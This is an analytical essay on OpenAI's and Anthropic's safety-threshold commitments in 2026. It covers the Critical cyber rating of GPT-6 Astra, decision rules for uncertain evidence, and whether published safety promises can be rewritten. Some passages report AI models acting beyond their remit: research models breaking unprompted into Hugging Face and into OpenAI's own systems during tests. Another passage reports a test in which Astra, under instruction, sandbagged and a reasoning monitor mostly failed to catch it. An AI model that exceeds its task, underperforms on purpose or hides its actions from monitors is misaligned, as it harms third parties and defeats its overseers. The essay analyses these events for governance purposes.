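Anthropic had little to lose whichever way it decided about Claude Opus 4.6. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced similar doubt about a threshold with a much more serious consequence. If one of its models reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

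A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately strengthened it against attack.

- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

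OpenAI does not say how sure it has to be that a model meets one of them.

### The July attack

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan that on a plain reading the threshold had been met. But he saw room for doubt in the words "of all severity levels", because the models might not have exploited the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan directly, but said it was reviewing the incident and would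 publish a technical report.

Johnston's doubt affects only the condition about unknown flaws. The condition about novel strategies doesn't mention severity, and OpenAI came close to describing it when it wrote in the technical report that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than that condition allows.

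OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not novel, since the attack relied partly on other people's security mistakes. It could also argue that the threshold describes what one model can do, whereas many cooperating agents carried out this attack. This second argument is weak, because OpenAI promises to test models with the best supporting software available, which clearly includes software that lets copies of a model work together.

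OpenAI made neither argument in its report and did not say whether the research model was High, Critical or neither. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, calls Astra the company's "first model to reach the Critical level". This implies that the research model had not reached that level, but OpenAI gave no reasons.

A Critical rating would have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on July 25, the day Nolan's article appeared. It might have mattered more for other models. On July 19, a model from the same family as Astra took part in a separate attack on OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had already rated one model Critical, it would have found it harder to continue normal development of newer models before testing them.

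### The decision about Astra

OpenAI reached its decision about Astra over about four weeks:

- *August 7.* It announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

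- *August 18.* It disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.

- *August 28.* It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.

- *September 1.* It announced that Astra was Critical.

- *September 3.* It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Astra's status between August 7 and September 1 confused people. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI had said only that it might be. OpenAI's framework has no status for a model that might be Critical, and it sets no deadline for the deeper research the Safety Advisory Group can request.

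The evidence for the September decision was strong but not uniform. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

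The security company Irregular also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's staff and Irregular can both be right, because OpenAI has not defined how much protection makes a target "hardened" or how many systems count as "many". It also did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Her summary left out "all severity levels", the words that had made Johnston hesitate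 in July.

A company that wanted to deny that the trigger had been met could have cited any of these gaps. OpenAI resolved them against itself, and its decision looks sound, although someone who demanded proof of every word in the definition might disagree. Its handling of the July model is harder to defend, because the evidence had similar gaps and OpenAI left the public to infer what it had decided.

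### Whether the pauses amounted to a halt

OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that some Astra training met the new security rules and continued, while a significant number of other tasks waited. The two-week pause may not have been a response to the August 7 finding. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident, so part or all of the pause may have come before August 7.

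Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began only when OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical, it may have had no effect, because OpenAI announced that determination together with its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for release. A promise to halt does little to constrain a company that can delay the determination until its safeguards are ready.

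OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do, so the more natural reading is that the duty begins when the model gains the ability. Astra may have had that ability by August 7. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI kept training the model and the August version may have been weaker than later ones. A stricter reading would start the duty on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule the ability out.

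OpenAI's best defense is that the promised halt is meant to prevent dangerous development without adequate protection, and OpenAI stopped the work that lacked it. The framework also asks for "additional safeguards" during the development of models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects will, which suggests that protected work may continue. A complete stop might also have prevented the tests that showed what Astra could do. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved tasks to the more secure systems.

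Critics can answer that slowing down is not halting. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that both OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". It is also hard to check whether OpenAI had met the condition for ending a halt. In its table of thresholds, the entry for the High level refers to an appendix on safeguards, but the entry for the Critical level does not. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still planning the rewrite in mid-August.

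The wording favors the critics if the duty had begun by August 7, because training Astra on a smaller scale is still development. OpenAI still served part of the halt's purpose, and it accepted delays and gave up computing power to do so. It could have avoided the dispute by listing the kinds of work allowed during a halt, such as safety tests in isolated systems.

### Three rules for doubtful evidence

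On August 7, OpenAI began taking precautions because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included stronger security against theft and filters meant to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step precautionary. It had not determined that the model had reached the threshold that required these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models.

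Anthropic applied the whole ASL-3 standard, while OpenAI applied only part of what it had promised for Critical. But Anthropic's choice was easier, because ASL-3 let it release the model. In February 2026, when Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automated research, the company relied on a staff survey to conclude that the model was below it.

A second possible rule is to act if it is more likely than not that the model has crossed the threshold. This is the ordinary standard in civil courts, and Fresenius had to meet it to get out of buying Akorn. It treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

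The least cautious rule is to wait for definitive evidence. OpenAI came close to following this rule in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when it treated a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply safeguards.

OpenAI's framework uses several other standards. OpenAI tests any new release that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold it has not prepared for. It starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and its advisers can recommend a release when they are "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. It promises only "holistic judgment" in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. It also wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which means few false alarms and few misses. But making a test more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, and OpenAI does not say which mistake it would rather make.

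In biology, OpenAI has chosen to risk false alarms. When Astra refused to answer a question on a test for the High level, OpenAI counted the refusal as a correct answer, in case the model could have answered correctly. This raised Astra's score on one test from 63% to 90%, above the warning level of 80%. OpenAI thought the test might have become too easy to be useful, but as a precaution it still treated the model as High.

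Low scores may understate what a model can do. OpenAI regards any single set of results as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on one test and to hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it hid its hacking ability. But waiting for definitive evidence becomes riskier as models get better at hiding what they can do.

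The rule of acting whenever a threshold can't be ruled out has a different weakness. Nobody can be completely certain that a model is below the threshold, so taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, and someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

### How likely is likely enough

A simple calculation shows how to choose that level. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer can make two mistakes:

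- It can take precautions when the model has not crossed the threshold. This is a false alarm, and its cost is *F*. For a halt, *F* includes lost time and sales, and the benefits that customers miss.

- It can fail to take precautions when the model has crossed the threshold. This is a miss, and its cost is *M*: the harm that the precautions would have prevented, minus what they would have cost.

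If the developer acts, it makes a mistake only if the model has not crossed the threshold, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. It should therefore act when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 9. The cut-off is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If there is a 20% chance that the model has reached the threshold, the expected loss is 0.8 from acting and 1.8 from not acting, so the developer should act even though the model is probably below the threshold. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from not acting, so the developer should wait.

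The formula also works in reverse, so each rule for doubtful evidence implies a view about how bad the two mistakes are. The 5% and 95% cut-offs below are illustrative because neither company has given a number.

| Rule | Cut-off | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the threshold can't be ruled out | 5% | 19 times the cost of a false alarm |
| Act if it is more likely than not | 50% | The same as a false alarm |
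| Wait for definitive evidence | 95% | One nineteenth of the cost of a false alarm |

Waiting for definitive evidence about a Critical ability therefore makes sense only if an unnecessary halt would be far worse than a missed danger. *M* depends partly on the size of the harm, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which makes that condition sound absurd. But *M* also depends on how much the missing precautions raise the chance of a catastrophe, because a miss doesn't always lead to one.

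Suppose a halt costs $200 million and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. If missing the threshold raises the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected harm is $2 billion. Subtracting the cost of the halt leaves an *M* of $1.8 billion, and the cut-off is 10%. If missing the threshold raises the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected harm is $20 million, which is less than the cost of the halt, so halting would not be worthwhile even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore disagree about when to halt.

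The disruption from a false alarm also depends on the precaution. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, which is probably much less disruptive than a long halt. It makes sense to require more evidence before taking a more disruptive step, as long as the milder steps prevent much of the harm. This is the strongest justification for OpenAI's partial measures in August. But a halt was the only main consequence OpenAI had attached to the Critical level.

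### Who bears the cost of each mistake

A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss. In the example with *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, suppose that only one of the nine units of harm falls on the developer. If it considers only harm to itself, its cut-off is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If it bears only a tenth of a unit, the cut-off rises to 91%. In either case, the developer could estimate the probability honestly and still act much too late.

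For example, on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a hacking test in which agents were behaving suspiciously. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI would have lost some test results by stopping it, and doing so might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

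Hugging Face bore much of the damage from that attack. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size. The lawsuits that followed may increase OpenAI's share of the cost. If developers expected to pay for most of the harm, the cut-off they chose would be closer to the right one for everybody.

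Giving the decision to someone else doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because officials might expect blame for a disaster but not for delaying a useful product. If they felt the full harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, they would act at a probability of about 1%. That would also be a mistake, since some of the benefits people would lose are protective. OpenAI wants Astra to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use them, and it warned in September that the model's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

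### What a clear rule would look like

OpenAI already has a clear rule for a smaller decision. When its monitoring system reports that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to investigate. If they "cannot conclusively determine" in that time that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The rule sets a standard of proof, a deadline and a default, and it puts the burden on the people who want to continue.

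OpenAI could write the same elements into its Critical threshold. For example, it could promise to treat a model as Critical from the day its results pass a warning level until the Safety Advisory Group puts the probability below 10% and publishes its reasons. Like Delaware's rule for buyers, this would put the burden of proof on the party that wants to escape its promise. Here that party is OpenAI, which also has the model and the test records. The promise would have to cover research models that OpenAI doesn't intend to release, because the main model in the July attack was one of these.

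Under that rule, the duty to halt would have begun by August 7 if Astra's early results had passed the warning level. To resume the prohibited work, OpenAI would have had to either show that the model was probably not Critical or specify safeguards that met a published standard.

A probability estimate can look more exact than the judgment behind it. Advisers who wanted to avoid a halt could report a probability of 9%, and nobody could prove them wrong about a single model. OpenAI could make such underestimates harder to get away with by asking outside testers such as Irregular for blind estimates, as Anthropic could for its research threshold. But it might take years to collect enough cases to show that the advisers' estimates were too low. Until then, the default for unclear results would matter more than the exact percentage.

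## Can the promise be rewritten before it is tested?

A company that has accepted a strict burden of proof can still escape it by changing its promise before anyone applies the test. OpenAI has not made clear whether it has abandoned a promise it made in 2018.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This *stop-and-assist* promise has four conditions:

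- Another project has the right values. OpenAI did not say whose values it had in mind.
- That project takes safety seriously.
- It is close to building AGI. As a typical trigger, OpenAI suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".
- It comes close "before we do".

The last condition is ambiguous. It could mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI gets close, or before OpenAI has finished. If both became close in the same month, OpenAI would have to help only on the second reading. That reading fits the promise's purpose better, because a race is most dangerous when the competitors are level. But it might also require OpenAI to assist a rival that was slightly behind it.

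An essay published in March 2026 argued that the trigger had occurred, citing Altman's forecasts of AGI and rankings of the leading models. The forecasts are good evidence about timing, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss its own chief executive's expectations. But a forecast that AGI will arrive soon doesn't show that a particular rival will build it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and four companies have chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% of being first. None of them has a better-than-even chance of being first. If arriving second also counts as "success", more than one company can succeed, so several could have chances above 50%. The Charter doesn't specify whether arriving second counts. Altman's remark in late 2025 that "we built AGI" would even count against the essay, because no rival can be close to building AGI before OpenAI if OpenAI has already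 built it.

Rankings show that a rival's models did better on certain tests at a certain time. They can suggest that OpenAI wasn't clearly ahead, but they don't measure how close any company is to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anyone who relies on them has to assume that the top-ranked company is also the closest to AGI.

Neither kind of evidence concerns a rival's values or attitude to safety, so the essay must also assume that some rival meets the promise's requirements on both. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could point out that Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause only weeks earlier. The forecasts and rankings gave OpenAI a good reason to explain how it understood its promise, but they didn't show that the promise's conditions had been met.

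Even a clear trigger would have left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The rival would have to want the help, and competition authorities would probably examine any deal in which two leading companies stopped competing.

### Whether the Charter still stands

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist promise is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman predicts that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The passage contains no trigger and no promise to stop competing.

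Altman also wrote that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or explain what had become of its promises. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) treated the new text as a rewrite of the company's principles. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guided its work. But the Charter was still on its website in August, introduced as a description of the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission.

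OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general make the Charter harder to discard. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for concessions. One concession, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), is that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI also agreed, in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), that the company "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use.

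The memorandum has gaps. OpenAI could publish the promise without keeping it. The memorandum also identifies the Charter by its web address, so OpenAI could argue that it only has to publish whatever text is there at the time. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of certain changes, but a change to the Charter is not on the list. (The "Delaware charter" on the list is the company's certificate of incorporation, a different document.) Delaware's Attorney General is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but OpenAI could say that a promise about rivals has nothing to do with governance.

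Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee, considers the promise preserved. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaign adds that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

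This may understate what the attorneys general could do. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides agree in writing. The Attorney General could argue there that deleting the Charter, or openly disregarding its principles, breaks the agreement. Making OpenAI assist a particular rival would be much harder, because OpenAI agreed only to use the Charter's "principles" and wrote that a typical trigger "might be" the two-year test. The Charter therefore probably still stands, but the agreements don't clearly oblige OpenAI to carry out this promise.

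OpenAI could settle the matter in one sentence by confirming that it remains committed to the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it in September to do so in its first annual report on its mission, and to describe any preparations for keeping the promise.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic was much more open about withdrawing a promise. In 2023 it had promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for a given level of capability. Apart from an exception for extreme emergencies, the promise did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic removed it on February 24, 2026, and published its reasons the same day.

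Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy's structure. Its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report from the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by writing easy standards for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

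The third reason, that the safeguards are hard to build, can't by itself justify dropping a promise to pause. Such a promise is meant for the situation in which the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic also needs its argument that a pause by one company would be self-defeating.

Critics' main complaint was that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had benefited from people's trust and should face consequences for disappointing them. He did not ask the company to keep a bad promise just because it had made one, and he thought withdrawing the promise early was more honest than quietly breaking it later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". When someone doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would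 pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the doubter couldn't have read it.

Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy always allowed revision. Hubinger maintains that he said where the lines were and never said they wouldn't move. That is a fair reading of his words, but a listener could easily have understood them to mean that the lines were fixed. The written provision for revision counts for less if employees were telling people in conversation that the company had bound itself.

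Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he disagreed with the company about whether it had broken a promise. Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Anthropic's pause in general releases could eventually meet that test, but it began on November 30 and is less than a week old.

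### OpenAI plans a new Preparedness Framework

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. It intended to involve outside organizations but gave no date. The rewrite had already begun, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

The framework needed revision. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that by September the text was 17 months old and did not mention the company's new structure. It also contained no safeguards designed for a Critical model, so the campaign accused OpenAI of improvising the safeguards for Astra.

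OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework by early December, and that framework, with its promise to halt development at the Critical level, seems to remain in force. On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company contains, tests and monitors models from training to release.

In a new version, OpenAI could improve that promise by specifying which safeguards would end a halt and what work may continue during one. It could also replace the halt with a list of precautions, as it did with Astra. Its Frontier Governance Framework already omits the halt. Unlike in 2025, OpenAI would be writing after seeing the burdens of a Critical rating, and it can now roughly predict which of its next models will receive one.

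### What the law allows

One party to a contract normally can't change it alone. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to remove the AGI clause from their contract. But a developer can change its published safety policy without anyone's agreement, unless it has promised otherwise.

Courts may give a company this freedom even when its policy has become part of a contract. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that if their jobs disappeared it would retrain and reassign them, so long as no change materially affected its business plan. It withdrew the policy in 1992, and managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that even if no such change has occurred, an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned. Pacific Bell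 could therefore withdraw the whole promise without showing that its vague trigger had been met.

People without a contract can sometimes use *promissory estoppel*. Under Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a promise can be binding if the company should have expected people to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement would avoid an injustice. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job to join Anthropic because of its promise to pause might try this argument. Anthropic hoped its policy would influence people, since it wanted other companies to copy it. The researcher would find it harder to show that it was reasonable to rely on a policy that allowed revision, and assurances from senior staff would help most. A court can limit the remedy, so it would be more likely to award lost pay than to order a pause. Most members of the public couldn't use the doctrine,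 because the promise didn't change what they did.

The law on deceptive statements protects a wider group, but only from being deceived. A developer that announces a change hasn't deceived anyone, unless it never meant to keep the original promise. It faces greater legal risk if it abandons a promise but leaves the text on its website, so OpenAI has a legal reason to clarify the status of the Charter.

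Regulators have also objected to retroactive changes. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course for children. Gateway had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information customers had given it under the old ones. On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

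California's SB 53 lets a large developer amend its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect. OpenAI could also rewrite the Preparedness Framework without having to meet this requirement if it did not change its separate legal document.

### Three ways to limit changes

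OpenAI could promise advance notice before it weakens a threshold, which would give employees, officials and outside experts time to object. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General already requires it to give 21 days' notice before moving its headquarters out of the state, and advance notice of material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee.

Three weeks' notice might not be enough. If OpenAI had given 21 days' notice of a weaker threshold on August 7, when it first warned about Astra, the new wording would have taken effect on August 28, four days before it rated the model Critical. A longer notice period would help, but a developer that expected trouble could give notice earlier.

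*No change for models already in training.* Under this rule, the framework in force when a model's training begins would apply to that model permanently, much as Gateway's customers kept the terms in force when they handed over their information. The large training run that OpenAI restarted on August 28 would stay under the April 2025 text, including the halt, even if the company later revised it. A developer could still weaken its rules for future models, but only before seeing those models' test results.

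The main difficulty is deciding when a new model begins. Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and Google's dispute over Deep Think showed that it can matter a great deal whether a release counts as new. The framework would have to define when a new model begins, for example by treating every large training run as the start of one.

A developer could agree not to weaken a threshold unless someone else approved. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may already have this power, because the memorandum gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But OpenAI hasn't published the exact scope of the committee's rights, and by *OpenAI Report Card*'s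 count, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. An attorney general or an independent panel would have fewer ties to the company but would be slower and less familiar with the technology.

All three limits make bad thresholds harder to correct, and developers do write bad thresholds. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". If OpenAI had promised then never to release anything more capable than GPT-2, it would have had to break the promise or give up products that turned out to be useful. Karnofsky argues more generally, in Mowshowitz's summary, that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely, so they will regret some of them.

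This is a good argument for allowing changes, but not for letting the company make them alone after it has seen results that would trigger the commitment under the old wording. The limits can also be stricter for weakening a threshold than for tightening it. A developer should be free to tighten a threshold immediately, since a delay would protect nobody. It should be able to weaken one for future models after giving notice and reasons. To weaken one for a model already in training, it should need outside consent, which an arbiter could give quickly if harmless models were clearly meeting the threshold. Some changes, like Anthropic's July revision of its threshold for automated research, are hard to classify as tighter or weaker. Treating these as weaker until an outsider agrees otherwise would make the company that wants the change responsible for justifying it.

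Under these rules, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its promise to pause, but the promise would have continued to apply to the models it was training in February 2026 unless an outsider had exempted them. A company that can't easily take back a promise may decide not to make it, so the public would lose some useful commitments. But the public would also be less likely to trust a commitment that the company could withdraw as soon as it became hard to keep.
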